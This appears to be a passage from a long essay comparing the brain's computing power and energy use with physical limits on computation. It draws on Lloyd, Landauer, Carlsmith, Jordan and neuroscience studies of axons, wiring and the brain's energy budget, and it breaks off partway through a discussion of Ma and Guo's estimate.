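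Lloyd compares the inside of such a computer to a thermonuclear explosion. Each bit could flip more than 10<sup>19</sup> times a second, so it would flip billions of times before light could cross the machine. Errors would be a worse problem, because correcting one means erasing the wrong bit and getting rid of the heat this produces. The surface could radiate heat fast enough only if fewer than one operation in ten billion produced an error. At that error rate, the machine would take in and give off 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, slightly more than the Sun emits.

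Squeezing the kilogram into a smaller space would let signals cross it sooner. At the extreme, it would become a black hole with a radius of 1.5 × 10<sup>-27</sup> metres. It would still perform 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second, but on only 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits, about 14 times the estimated capacity of the brain's synapses. It would evaporate in about 10<sup>-19</sup> seconds. Determining whether anyone could program it, even in principle, would require a theory of quantum gravity, which does not yet exist.

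Lloyd also considered a version made of ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10<sup>25</sup> atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and the natural forces between nuclei and electrons switched the bits, each bit could change about 10<sup>15</sup> times a second, the same rate as for one electronvolt. The total would be 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second. Carlsmith's estimate for matching the brain was 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s. Even if a FLOP took ten thousand elementary operations, Lloyd's total would be 21 orders of magnitude higher than the brain estimate.

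Heat would also rule out this machine unless it were almost perfectly reversible. If every operation erased one bit at room temperature, the machine would give off at least nearly 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> watts under the Landauer limit, well over a hundred times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If only one operation in ten billion erased a bit, a machine the size of a carton of milk would still give off about 3 billion watts, as much as three large power stations. The Landauer limit is therefore much tighter than the speed limit for a computer that discards information. At the Landauer limit, a 20-watt brain could erase bits at a rate 18 orders of magnitude below the rate at which ordinary matter could perform operations if speed were the only limit.

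Lloyd's calculation puts the limits that quantum mechanics and gravity set on computing far above the level of the brain. It is not evidence that anyone could build a machine close to those limits, and Lloyd writes that there is no guarantee of ever reaching them. Physicists had already flipped single nuclei at the maximum speed for the energy involved, but that energy was only the tiny amount in the interaction between the nucleus and a magnetic field. Nearly all the energy in Lloyd's figure is in the mass of the particles, and nobody knows how to release and control it.

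Large machines must also meet requirements that a single nucleus in a laboratory does not. Xue and Ratner, in *Molecular Electronics*, point out that a signal in a real computer passes through thousands of devices and degrades a little at each. Every device therefore has to restore the signal to a standard level, pass it on to several others and be unaffected by disturbances from the devices it feeds. Transistors do this by using many electrons for each bit. Getting data in and out is also a problem, because reading a memory of 10<sup>23</sup> bits one after another at a trillion bits a second would take thousands of years.

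### Tighter limits from gravity

Bremermann ignored the size of the processor. Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, added the conditions that a step cannot finish before light has crossed the processor and that the processor must be large enough not to collapse into a black hole. Extra mass allows faster steps under Bremermann's formula, but it also makes the smallest possible processor larger, so light takes longer to cross it. The two effects balance at a step time of about 10<sup>-43</sup> seconds. No processor that does one thing at a time could exceed 10<sup>43</sup> steps a second, whatever its mass, although many processors working in parallel could exceed that rate together.

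Gambini, Porto and Pullin (2005), in *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, instead derive a limit from the accuracy of clocks. A more accurate clock needs more mass, and too much mass in one place becomes a black hole, so they argue that no clock can be perfect. Small timing errors disturb quantum states, and at Lloyd's full speed the errors would build up faster than the machine could correct them. They reduce his figure to 10<sup>47</sup> operations a second if the machine does many operations at once, and 10<sup>42</sup> if it puts all its energy into one at a time. The effect on ordinary matter is small, with limits of 10<sup>40</sup> operations a second for many at once and 10<sup>39</sup> for one at a time.

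These corrections depend on speculative ideas about quantum gravity. If they are right, they matter a good deal for Lloyd's laptop but hardly at all for the brain, because the lowest of these figures is still 24 orders of magnitude above 10<sup>15</sup>.

### Does energy limit computing at all?

Lloyd's speed limit assumes that every operation takes the machine to a new, distinguishable state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) showed that operations don't have to do this.

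Jordan's design adapts an old one by Richard Feynman. Alongside the data, it has a counter that tracks how many gates the machine has applied. Normally each count would be a distinguishable state. In Jordan's machine, the counter is a quantum wave spread over roughly as many counts as there are gates in the calculation. Each gate shifts the wave by a tiny fraction of its width, so the states before and after overlap almost completely. The machine therefore applies a vast number of gates before the wave has moved far enough to be clearly distinguishable from where it began.

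A calculation with a billion gates thus passes through only about three distinguishable states and takes roughly as long as flipping a single bit with the same energy. Jordan adds idle steps at both ends, so the whole wave starts before the first real gate and most of it finishes after the last one. In his worked example, a measurement at the end yields a completed calculation at least 88 per cent of the time.

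In this design, the number of gates per second for each joule grows with the length of the calculation, so it has no upper limit. Unless the forces between the machine's parts also become stronger, its speed stays constant at best while the energy measures in the theorems shrink. Jordan leaves open whether capping the strength of the forces would restore a limit on speed, and whether such a delicate machine could work despite noise.

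The review *Quantum speed limits* (2017) repeats Jordan's conclusion that energy alone does not determine how fast a computer can run. Jordan nevertheless thinks unlimited speed is unlikely, because bits take up space and signals between them cannot travel faster than light. In a litre containing 10<sup>25</sup> atoms, neighbouring atoms are about half a nanometre apart, a distance light covers in 1.5 × 10<sup>-18</sup> seconds. One operation per atom in that time would give nearly 10<sup>43</sup> operations a second, several hundred times Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter.

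Lloyd's figure is therefore not a strict limit, though many writers have treated it as one. Jordan's objection can only raise the limit, so it doesn't support placing the limit near the brain's performance.

### How much living things compute

The physicist Philip Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, estimated that all organisms with complex cells have performed about 10<sup>60</sup> operations in Earth's history. This is the square root of 10<sup>120</sup>, Lloyd's maximum for the observable universe since it began. Kurian also argued that certain protein fibres in cells, in which many molecules share a single particle of light and emit it together, operate within two orders of magnitude of the Margolus-Levitin limit. Experiments support the shared emission, but the claim that the fibres use it to compute is a conjecture.

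Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, tried to check these numbers and got between 10<sup>50</sup> and 10<sup>52</sup> operations for all life. They attribute the difference to Kurian's upper figure, which treats the entire mass of living things as energy for computing. Cells run on chemistry, which releases only a tiny part of that energy. Lloyd and Reilly instead count chemical events, such as making or breaking a bond. Photosynthesis captures 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> watts, enough for 10<sup>33</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> such events a second. Their approach is more realistic because it counts only energy that organisms use.

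*Life's Energy and Information* cites an earlier estimate of 10<sup>35</sup> bits a second for all life. That estimate also started from photosynthesis, but it assumed that life computes about as efficiently as the Landauer limit allows, so it isn't evidence that life is that efficient.

Lloyd and Reilly estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, multiplying 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 10 spikes a second, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10,000 signalling molecules per synapse. Counting spikes or synaptic events instead of molecules lowers the figure to between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup>. The whole body performs 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> chemical operations a second, and they estimate that the brain's signalling accounts for at most a few per cent of these. By this measure, keeping a person's cells alive takes far more computation than thinking does,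 so the measure is a poor guide to intelligence.

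## Signal speed, wiring and the size of brains

Brains operate far below the limits set by quantum mechanics and gravity. The usual argument that brains have little room to improve relies instead on the fact that nerve fibres are slow and cannot get much thinner, and that a bigger brain needs more of them.

### How a spike travels

A spike moves along an axon by triggering a new spike just ahead of it. Sodium ions rush in through open channels, and some of the current they carry flows inside the axon to the resting membrane ahead. There it raises the voltage until more sodium channels open. The spike's speed depends on how quickly this current charges the next stretch of membrane.

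Thick axons carry spikes faster because current flows along them more easily. Doubling the diameter doubles the area of membrane to charge in each millimetre, but quadruples the cross-section, which cuts internal resistance to a quarter. As a result, speed grows with the square root of the diameter. As a rule of thumb, a bare axon carries spikes at √d metres a second, where d is its diameter in micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The squid's giant axon is half a millimetre thick and conducts at about 22 metres a second, according to *A computational study of the impact of inhomogeneous internodal lengths*.

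Myelin, a fatty insulation that wraps around the axon with small gaps at intervals, raises the speed much further. Insulated membrane stores little charge and leaks little current, so the voltage rises quickly at the next gap, and only the gaps have to regenerate the spike. A myelinated axon can conduct ten or more times faster than a bare one of the same size. Its speed is also proportional to the diameter itself because, as *Action potential propagation and synchronisation in myelinated axons* explains, thicker fibres have gaps further apart and current reaches further along them. A fibre 20 micrometres thick conducts at about 86 metres a second in *Simulation insights on the compound action potential in multifascicular nerves*. By the rule of thumb, a bare axon would have to be more than 7 millimetres thick to match it.

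Nerve fibres usually carry signals at 1 to 100 metres a second, and most of the brain's wiring is near or below the bottom of that range. Many axons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, are thin and uninsulated. *Biased Inter-columnar Communication and Short-Term Plasticity in Mouse Barrel Cortex* reports that signals crossed the cortex in slices of mouse brain at only about 0.1 metres a second, including delays at synapses.

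Two recent studies give signal speeds for the longer connections in the human brain. Ruthig, Edler von der Planitz and colleagues (2025), in *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons*, measured nearly 400,000 myelinated fibres from five donated brains under an electron microscope. They used the fibres' thickness to estimate a median speed of 3.4 metres a second in the corpus callosum, which joins the two halves of the brain, and 2.7 metres a second in short fibres just under the cortex. Van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023), in *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*, timed signals directly in 74 people with epilepsy who had electrodes on the surface of their brains, by stimulating one region and recording when another responded. In adults, the long connections carried signals at 3 to 6 metres a second, about twice as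 fast as in children, with delays of 20 to 30 milliseconds.

A human brain is roughly 15 centimetres long. A signal would cross it in 1.5 milliseconds at 100 metres a second and in 150 milliseconds at 1 metre a second. At 5 metres a second, a typical speed for the long connections, it takes 30 milliseconds. Light covers the same distance 60 million times faster than that, in half a nanosecond.

### Why axons cannot get much thinner

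Thinner axons would save energy and let neurons pack more closely, which would shorten the distances between them. But unreliable ion channels limit how thin axons can be. A channel is a protein valve a few nanometres across, small enough for thermal motion to open or shut it. The voltage across the membrane only changes the probability that the channel opens or shuts.

In a thick axon, a channel that opens spontaneously does no harm because its current spreads along the fibre. A thin axon has a much higher internal resistance, so the current stays near the channel. If the channel stays open long enough, it can charge the membrane to threshold on its own and trigger a spike without any incoming signal.

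Thin axons are hard to record from, so Faisal and Laughlin (2002), in *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons*, built a computer model in which every channel opened and closed at random, with odds that depended on the voltage. The membrane had 60 sodium and 18 potassium channels per square micrometre, which gives an axon 0.1 micrometres thick only about 19 sodium channels per micrometre of length. The model covered diameters from 0.025 to 3 micrometres. Below 0.1 micrometres, an axon one millimetre long produced more than five false spikes a second, and doubling or halving the number of channels made little difference. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, cites an estimate that the brain's energy supply supports an average of about seven spikes a second per axon, so the false spikes would be nearly as common as real ones.

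Faisal and Laughlin published the full study with John White in 2005. According to BioNumbers' *Diameter of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, the study found that false spikes start to exceed one every 50 seconds at diameters of 0.15 to 0.3 micrometres. The rate rises exponentially in thinner axons, and communication breaks down below 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres. The thinnest known axons are about 0.1 micrometres across. Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become "impossibly noisy" at 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres, but according to the papers, false spikes only begin to be a problem near that range. Many axons in the cerebellum average 0.2 micrometres across and work.

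Noise also reduces the information carried by axons that are thick enough to work. In *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, Faisal and Laughlin (2007) sent identical trains of spikes down a simulated axon 0.2 micrometres thick. Over two millimetres, the typical error in a spike's timing grew from 0.38 to 0.6 milliseconds, and the information each spike carried fell from 3.5 bits to 2.6. Fewer than one spike in a hundred failed to arrive, and axons thicker than 0.5 micrometres were reliable. The local branches of cortical axons average 0.3 micrometres, so they could be at most about three times thinner, and they would lose information well before reaching that limit.

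A large improvement in ion channels looks unlikely. A channel that took more force to open would make fewer mistakes, but the neuron would have to spend more energy to operate it. Channels also have to sense voltage through the few ions that happen to be nearby, which move about at random. In *Thermal fluctuations set fundamental limits on ion channel function*, Betancourt and Machta (2026) calculated that this prevents any channel from measuring the voltage to better than about 10 millivolts in 10 microseconds, the time available to a channel in a fast axon. Real channels come within a factor of ten of this limit. The calculation assumes one particular way of sensing charge, and Betancourt and Machta cannot rule out that a different one would do better.

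A metal wire has no channels that could open by mistake, and it carries a signal without regenerating it at every point. Transistors do suffer from randomness. Scientific American noted in 2011 that a single misplaced boron atom would make a transistor of about 10 nanometres behave unpredictably. But 10 nanometres is a tenth of the width of the thinnest axon, and engineers can change the transistor's material or design.

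### Why bigger brains bring diminishing returns

If neurons cannot shrink much, a brain can gain more of them only by growing. Douglas Fox argued in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011) that growth soon stops helping, mainly because of the wiring it requires. Hofman notes that linking each of U units directly to every other takes U(U − 1) connections, so doubling the number of units roughly quadruples the number of connections. The wires must also be longer, which delays signals more unless the axons get thicker.

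Suppose a brain doubled in length, width and height, giving it eight times the volume and eight times as many neurons, each still with one long myelinated axon. For signals to cross the brain in the same time as before, each axon would have to be twice as long and twice as thick, taking up eight times the space. With eight times as many axons, the wiring would need 64 times its old volume in a brain only eight times larger. It would not fit, because white matter, the tissue that consists of long-range axons, already fills about a third of the human brain. Jan Karbowski, a neuroscientist, told Fox that if the corpus callosum grew in proportion to the rest of the brain, it would push the two halves so far apart that it cancelled any gain. Unmyelinated axons are even worse, because doubling their width doubles the energy they use but makes them only about 40 per cent faster.

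*Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* (Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues, 2021) compared brain scans from 14 primate species whose brain sizes span a factor of 350. Larger brains had sparser long-range connections, and signals needed more steps to get from one region to another, which adds delay. The left and right halves were also wired less alike. Mark Changizi, another of Fox's sources, thinks the specialised regions of large brains are mostly a way of coping with sparse long-range wiring, rather than a sign of intelligence.

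Losing long connections seems to matter. Fox describes a 2009 study led by Martijn van den Heuvel in which people with shorter paths between brain areas had higher IQs, and another in which faster communication was associated with better working memory. These are correlations, and the second study had only 29 subjects, but they fit the idea that delay and distance limit a brain's performance.

Hofman estimated the size beyond which a larger brain would stop gaining processing capacity. In monkeys and apes, including humans, white matter takes up a larger share of bigger brains, from 9 per cent in the pygmy marmoset to about 35 per cent in people. If this trend continued, white matter would fill about half of a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, which is more than twice the size of a human brain. At about 3,500 cubic centimetres, the cortex and its wiring would start to squeeze the parts of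 the brain beneath them, and Hofman takes this as the point of maximum processing capacity. He also cites an older calculation, based on how tightly the cortex can fold, that puts the turning point at 2,800 cubic centimetres.

Hofman concludes that humans have "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence", but his ceiling is two and a half times our present brain size, which is hard to call near. It also comes from extending curves well past the largest brain in the data and assuming that brain design stays the same, though it has changed before. In most mammals, neurons get bigger as brains do, and a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms. Primate neurons hardly grow at all, so a human brain weighs only 1.4 kilograms. Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel (2013), in *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and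 gyrification*, likewise found that white matter expands much faster in rodents than in primates as the cortex gains neurons. A maximum size for an intelligent brain calculated from rodents would therefore be wrong for primates.

### Food, pregnancy and birth

An animal also has to supply its brain with energy. According to *From fossils to mind*, average brain volume rose from about 600 cubic centimetres in our ancestor *Homo habilis* to 1,350 in humans today. The brain uses a fifth of the body's resting energy in adults and more than 60 per cent in children at the age when connections form fastest. Researchers disagree about how our ancestors met the energy demands of larger brains.

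In 1995 the anthropologists Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed that humans freed energy for their brains by having smaller guts, which are small for a primate of our size. Ana Navarrete and colleagues tested the idea on 100 species of mammals in 2011 and found no tendency for bigger brains to go with smaller guts. Another proposal is that cooking provided the energy, because cooked food yields more calories and is easier to digest. A gorilla has to eat for about eight hours a day to support a brain with 30 billion neurons, as *Econeurobiology and brain development in children* notes, and a human on raw food would hardly have time to eat enough for a brain with 86 billion. But the same review dates the first use of fire to about 1.5 million years ago, and Hofman puts the start of brain growth a million years earlier, so cooking may have helped later growth but can't explain how it began.

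Birth is the other traditional limit on brain size. The older explanation is that a pelvis suited to walking upright has room only for a small head, so human babies are born early in their development and their brains do most of their growing afterwards. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues argued in 2012 that the mother's metabolism determines when birth happens. By the end of pregnancy she uses about twice her normal resting energy, close to the most a person can sustain for months, and the fetus would soon need more than she could supply. (Dettmers's argument about pregnant women feeding two brains is also a metabolic one.) Anna Warrener and colleagues supported this view in 2015 by finding that walking with wider hips does not take more energy, so the need to walk upright may not have stopped the pelvis from evolving to be wider. Some researchers still defend the older explanation, and both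 limits could have played a part.

On either account, the limit applies to the brain at birth, and the adult brain can exceed it by growing for longer. Hofman therefore doubts that birth caps human brain size. He also cites an analysis showing that heat and blood supply would not limit the brain until it was at least ten times larger. Such a brain would use about 150 watts, twice as much as a whole resting body uses now. A person with that brain would need about 4,300 food calories a day before any exercise. That would have been disastrous for a forager, but an endurance athlete with plentiful food can eat that much. Caesarean sections have similarly loosened the limit at birth. These obstacles can explain why human brains evolved no larger, but they depended on how people lived, and none applies to a machine with a power supply.

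### Distance in large machines

Machines also face the wiring problem. Connecting 100,000 chips directly to one another would take about 10 billion one-way links, so engineers group chips into clusters and route signals between clusters through shared switches. Brains use a similar arrangement, with dense connections within regions and sparse ones between them. Wires of any material take up space and any signal takes time to travel, but signals can travel faster in machines, at close to the speed of light.

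The minimum time for a signal to cross a machine is the machine's width divided by the speed of light, 300,000 kilometres a second. The table compares machines of several sizes with a brain whose signals travel at 5 metres a second.

| System | Width | One-way delay | Crossings per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 15 cm | 30 milliseconds | 33 |
| Brain-sized machine | 15 cm | 0.5 nanoseconds | 2 billion |
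| Large building | 300 m | 1 microsecond | 1 million |
| City | 30 km | 0.1 milliseconds | 10,000 |
| Machine as wide as the Earth | 12,700 km | 42 milliseconds | 24 |

A signal takes 30 milliseconds to cross the brain. Light would take the same time to cross a machine about 9,000 kilometres wide. Practical links are slower, because light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in empty space and each switch adds a delay. Even so, a signal would take only 28 milliseconds to travel through a straight fibre from London to New York.

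The delay is a bigger problem for present chips, whose steps are much shorter than a neuron's. A chip running at 3 billion cycles a second completes one cycle in the time light takes to travel 10 centimetres. If it needed data from the far side of the 300-metre building, it would wait at least 6,000 cycles for its request to arrive and the reply to return. Programmers deal with this by keeping data near the chips that use it and by giving each chip other work while it waits. But if every step in a chain has to cross the building, the chain can run at no more than a million steps a second.

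The faster a machine runs, the smaller it has to be to stay as closely connected as a brain. If it ran a million times faster than a person, the brain's 30-millisecond delay would shrink to 30 nanoseconds, in which light travels 9 metres. A larger machine could still run at that speed, but its distant parts would have to do more work between messages. Capacity grows much faster than delay, though, because a machine ten times as wide has room for a thousand times as much hardware and only ten times the delay.

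## How much energy the brain spends on computing

The brain's signals travel far more slowly than physics allows, so the argument that the brain is near a physical limit rests mostly on its low power use. Comparing its 20 watts with the Landauer limit also requires knowing what share of that power goes to computing and how many operations the brain performs. Estimates of each vary by at least a factor of 100.

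### Where the 20 watts go

Cells get their energy by splitting ATP, a molecule they make using glucose and oxygen. Splitting one ATP molecule releases about 25 kT. An estimated 400 miles of capillaries carry the glucose and oxygen through the brain, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think?* (2025). At 20 watts, the brain can split at most about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> ATP molecules a second.

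Most of the energy for signalling goes to pumping sodium out of neurons. Sodium enters when a neuron fires or receives a signal, and a little leaks in even at rest. The pump uses one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions it removes, so researchers can calculate the energy a process uses from the number of ions that enter. David Attwell and Simon Laughlin did this for the rat's cortex in 2001, assuming that each neuron fires four times a second. They concluded that spikes took 47 per cent of the signalling energy.

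An earlier audit of the brain's energy use overestimated the share spent on spikes because it relied on measurements from the squid's giant axon. During a spike, sodium flows in and potassium flows out. If the two flows overlap, they partly cancel, and more sodium has to enter to produce the same change in voltage. In the squid, the overlap quadruples the sodium needed. Later recordings showed that spikes in mammals' cortical neurons need only 24 per cent more sodium than the theoretical minimum. *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) redid the audit with the new figure. The share for spikes fell to 21 per cent, and the largest share went to receptors, the channels that open on the receiving side of a synapse.

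| Process | Share of signalling energy, 2001 | Share of signalling energy, 2012 | Approximate watts out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptors on the receiving side of synapses | 34% | 50% | 7.5 |
| Spikes | 47% | 21% | 3 |
| Keeping neurons at their resting voltage | 13% | 20% | 3 |
| Releasing and recycling signalling molecules | 6% | 9% | 1.5 |
| General upkeep of cells | not counted | not counted | 5 |

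The last column applies the 2012 shares to a whole human brain, assuming that a quarter of the energy goes to upkeep, such as replacing proteins and carrying materials along axons. Some estimates for the whole brain put upkeep at half, which would shrink every other entry in the column by a third. Howarth and colleagues could account for only 54 to 82 per cent of the energy that rat cortex uses, and upkeep is the most likely reason for the gap.

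The shares of signalling energy also differ between parts of the brain. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, holds about four-fifths of the brain's neurons. Most of these are tiny granule cells with long axons and only about four active inputs each. In the cerebellum, keeping neurons at their resting voltage uses 54 per cent of the signalling energy, and receptors use only 22 per cent.

Researchers still disagree about how much energy synapses use. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* explains that early audits probably underestimated synapses' share because they assumed that arriving spikes release signalling molecules less often than they do. Estimates of the energy used to recycle those molecules may also be too low, according to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*. *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors* attributes 80 per cent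 of the brain's energy use to synapses, while Howarth and colleagues' figures imply 44 per cent once upkeep is included.

The brain's energy use doesn't depend much on how hard a person is thinking. *The restless brain* reports that a mental task often raises the brain's consumption by less than 5 per cent, or under one watt. Most of the brain's signalling continues with or without a task, so comparing a busy brain with a resting one cannot show how much power computing takes.

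### Computing and communicating

William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimated in 2021 that communication in the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, cites their work for a communication share of about 95 per cent, with the rest going to the neuron's equivalent of multiplying and adding.

The ratio of 35 to 1 depends on what counts as computing. The current through a receptor delivers a signal, but it also adds that signal to the others arriving at the same cell, which is the basic step in most models of how neurons compute. If all the energy used at receptors counted as computing, computing would take half of the signalling energy in Howarth and colleagues' audit. The ratio is therefore much less certain than the finding that neurons spend most of their energy on moving ions.

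Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, assign about 3 watts to computing and communication combined, citing Peter Lennie's 2003 audit. They assign another 9 watts to keeping the brain warm, which is odd because nearly all the energy the brain uses ends up as heat anyway. The 3 watts is still useful as a low estimate. At Levy and Calvert's ratio, computing would use a little under 0.1 watts of it.

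### How far the brain is from the Landauer limit

At the Landauer limit, a 20-watt brain could erase about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. Carlsmith uses a round figure of 10<sup>14</sup> synaptic events a second, so the limit allows about 70 million erasures per synaptic event. If each event erases one bit, the brain uses nearly eight orders of magnitude more energy than the limit requires.

The gap narrows if only part of the brain's power counts as spent on computing. With 3 watts, the ideal machine could erase 10 million bits per synaptic event. With a little under 0.1 watts, it could erase about 300,000, so the gap is still more than five orders of magnitude under the most favourable accounting. The full 20 watts is the right figure for estimating how far an ideal machine could improve on the brain, since a brain cannot work without wiring or upkeep. The smallest figure is relevant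 to the narrower question of how efficiently a neuron combines its inputs.

A synaptic event might erase more than one bit. Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the strength of a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a spike carries about ten bits. If each event erased ten bits, each of these gaps would be ten times smaller. A single synaptic event would have to erase nearly nine megabytes to close the largest gap.

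Laughlin and colleagues had found a similar gap in 1998 by estimating the energy that neurons use for each bit they handle. Synapses and cells used between 10<sup>5</sup> and 10<sup>8</sup> times the thermodynamic minimum, or roughly 4,000 to 4 million ATP molecules per bit. Whole spikes cost far more. By Lennie's estimate, one spike in the cortex takes 2.4 billion ATP molecules, or about 6 × 10<sup>10</sup> kT, although it delivers its signal to thousands of synapses. (Cannell measures the brain's wiring against a higher floor in *Brain Efficiency*, and puts it within about one order of magnitude of that.)

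### Counting the brain's operations

All these comparisons treat the synaptic event as the brain's basic operation. To convert synaptic events per second into FLOP/s, Carlsmith had to decide how many floating-point operations to count for each event.

In the simplest models, one FLOP is enough to add a synapse's contribution to the receiving neuron. More detailed models also simulate how the response changes over time and how learning changes the synapse's strength. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets about 50 FLOPs per event: one for the synapse's basic effect, 40 for simulating the response over 20 milliseconds, and at least ten for learning. Carlsmith allows between one and 100 FLOPs per event. Since the number of events is also uncertain by about a factor of ten either way, his plausible range is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.

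Learning could in principle push the total much higher, because synapses contain a lot of molecular machinery that nobody fully understands, but much of that machinery works slowly. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of the small spines that carry synapses appeared or vanished over two weeks. Such changes are so rare compared with spikes that a computer could do a very large calculation for each one without adding much to the total. The standard way of training artificial neural networks also only about doubles the computing needed for each step, though Carlsmith notes that nobody has established whether the brain learns in a similar way.

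He thinks estimates of this kind are more likely to be too high than too low, and a graphics chip shows why. Nvidia's V100 has about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. If neuroscientists found one, had no idea how it worked, and counted one FLOP per transistor per tick, they would estimate that it performs 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10<sup>14</sup>, which is 200,000 times fewer. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 3,000 transistors in a standard digital design, and many of a chip's other transistors store or move data.

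Something similar happened when enthusiasts simulated the 6502, an early microprocessor, transistor by transistor. The original chip ran at about a million cycles per second. The simulation ran at about a thousand, on a computer with a clock speed of roughly a billion cycles per second. A program that reproduced the chip's behavior without simulating its transistors would have been far faster.

A count of synaptic events could overstate how much the brain computes, because many neurons may work together on one calculation, as transistors do. Recordings suggest that the activity of thousands of neighbouring neurons often follows only about ten underlying variables. One explanation is that single neurons are unreliable, so the brain spreads each variable over many of them. A computer with reliable parts might need to calculate only those ten variables. The count could also be too low if neurons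 do important work that their spikes don't show.

Carlsmith checked the range by starting from tasks that computers can already do. One efficient image classifier uses about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOPs per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching them takes about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. He then guessed what fraction of the brain does comparable work, and how much bigger the program would have to be to see as well as a person. Different guesses gave totals between 10<sup>13</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. He gives these estimates little weight and suggests that the fraction of the brain doing comparable work may not be a meaningful quantity.

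The research group AI Impacts instead based its estimate on how much information the brain moves around. Supercomputers perform a fairly constant number of FLOPs per unit of communication, and a brain with the same ratio would perform 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. But this assumes that evolution produced the same balance between communication and computation as engineers did, and the balance in computers has changed over time.

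None of these methods is strong alone. Their estimates overlap, which is mildly reassuring, but they could all be wrong together, because each method uses present-day software or simple models of neurons to estimate what a FLOP can achieve.

### Using the limit as a ceiling

The Landauer limit gives an upper bound on the computing power needed to match the brain, which can be calculated without a model of neurons. If the brain can erase at most 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second, and one FLOP can reproduce whatever the brain achieves with each erasure, then 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s is enough to match it. The bound would be lower if the brain's work resembled digital arithmetic. An 8-bit FLOP erases at least eight bits, which would lower the bound to about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. The best standard circuit for multiplying 8-bit numbers erases about 512 bits, which would lower it to about 10<sup>19</sup>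 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith doesn't regard this as a proof, because the number of erasures is a poor measure of how hard a calculation is. For example, factoring a large product of two primes loses no information, because the number has only one pair of prime factors. A machine could in principle do it without erasing anything, yet it can take an enormous number of FLOPs. If the brain contained a nearly reversible process, it could likewise do a lot of computation per erasure, and the ceiling would not hold.

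He thinks that is unlikely, mainly because the brain's machinery wastes so much energy. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP, which would cap it at 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith points out that an argument like this rests on what biologists know about neurons and hardly uses Landauer's principle. Michael Frank, a reversible-computing engineer now at Vaire, told Carlsmith that some processes in the brain might be close to reversible, but Frank saw no evidence that biology uses anything like reversible computing.

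The physicists Carlsmith consulted accepted the ceiling on erasures but expected the true figure to be far below it. Jess Riedel told Open Philanthropy that he was very convinced by the ceiling. He expected the brain to compute much less than it allows because most of what happens in the brain, such as cell maintenance, produces heat without computing anything. He gave the example of the nerve signal that makes a leg kick. The signal needs only enough bits to specify how far the muscle should move, but it uses far more energy than the Landauer limit requires for those bits.

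In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020), Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, compared the ceiling on the brain's computing to the world's population as an upper bound on fraudulent votes in an American election. He found the ceiling useful mainly against people who say nobody has any idea how much the brain computes. He expected most of the brain's computing to be visible as information passing between synapses. Neurons look much alike across species, and he found it hard to believe that an animal with very few of them does vast hidden calculations inside each one. He also argued that the brain makes its signals large so they stand out from noise, which wastes energy as heat and rules out reversible operation.

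David Wolpert noted that the limit applies to a drop in entropy at each step of a calculation, while the brain constantly takes in new information, runs many calculations at once and keeps roughly the same entropy throughout. He told Open Philanthropy that a rigorous version would be a large research project, but he accepted the division as a first estimate. He thought that anyone who believes matching the brain takes much more than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s needs to address that estimate. He too expected the ceiling to be a large overestimate, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its axon.

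### Two estimates that differ by half a million

Ma and Guo calculate that the brain runs at 1.26 times the Landauer limit, while Sharma finds that it runs at about a million times the limit. Wang repeats Ma and Guo's figure in *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (2026), a commentary in the National Science Review, which also published their study. Wang concludes that evolution may have brought the brain almost to its limit.

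Ma and Guo model the brain as small groups of neurons whose spikes settle into repeating patterns, and they treat each distinct pattern as something the group can store. The number of patterns depends on the shortest time interval a neuron can distinguish. They set this interval to the Planck time, 5.4 × 10<sup>-44</sup> seconds, which they take as the physical limit. That gives the brain a memory of 7.48 × 10<sup>18</sup> bytes, or about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> bits.

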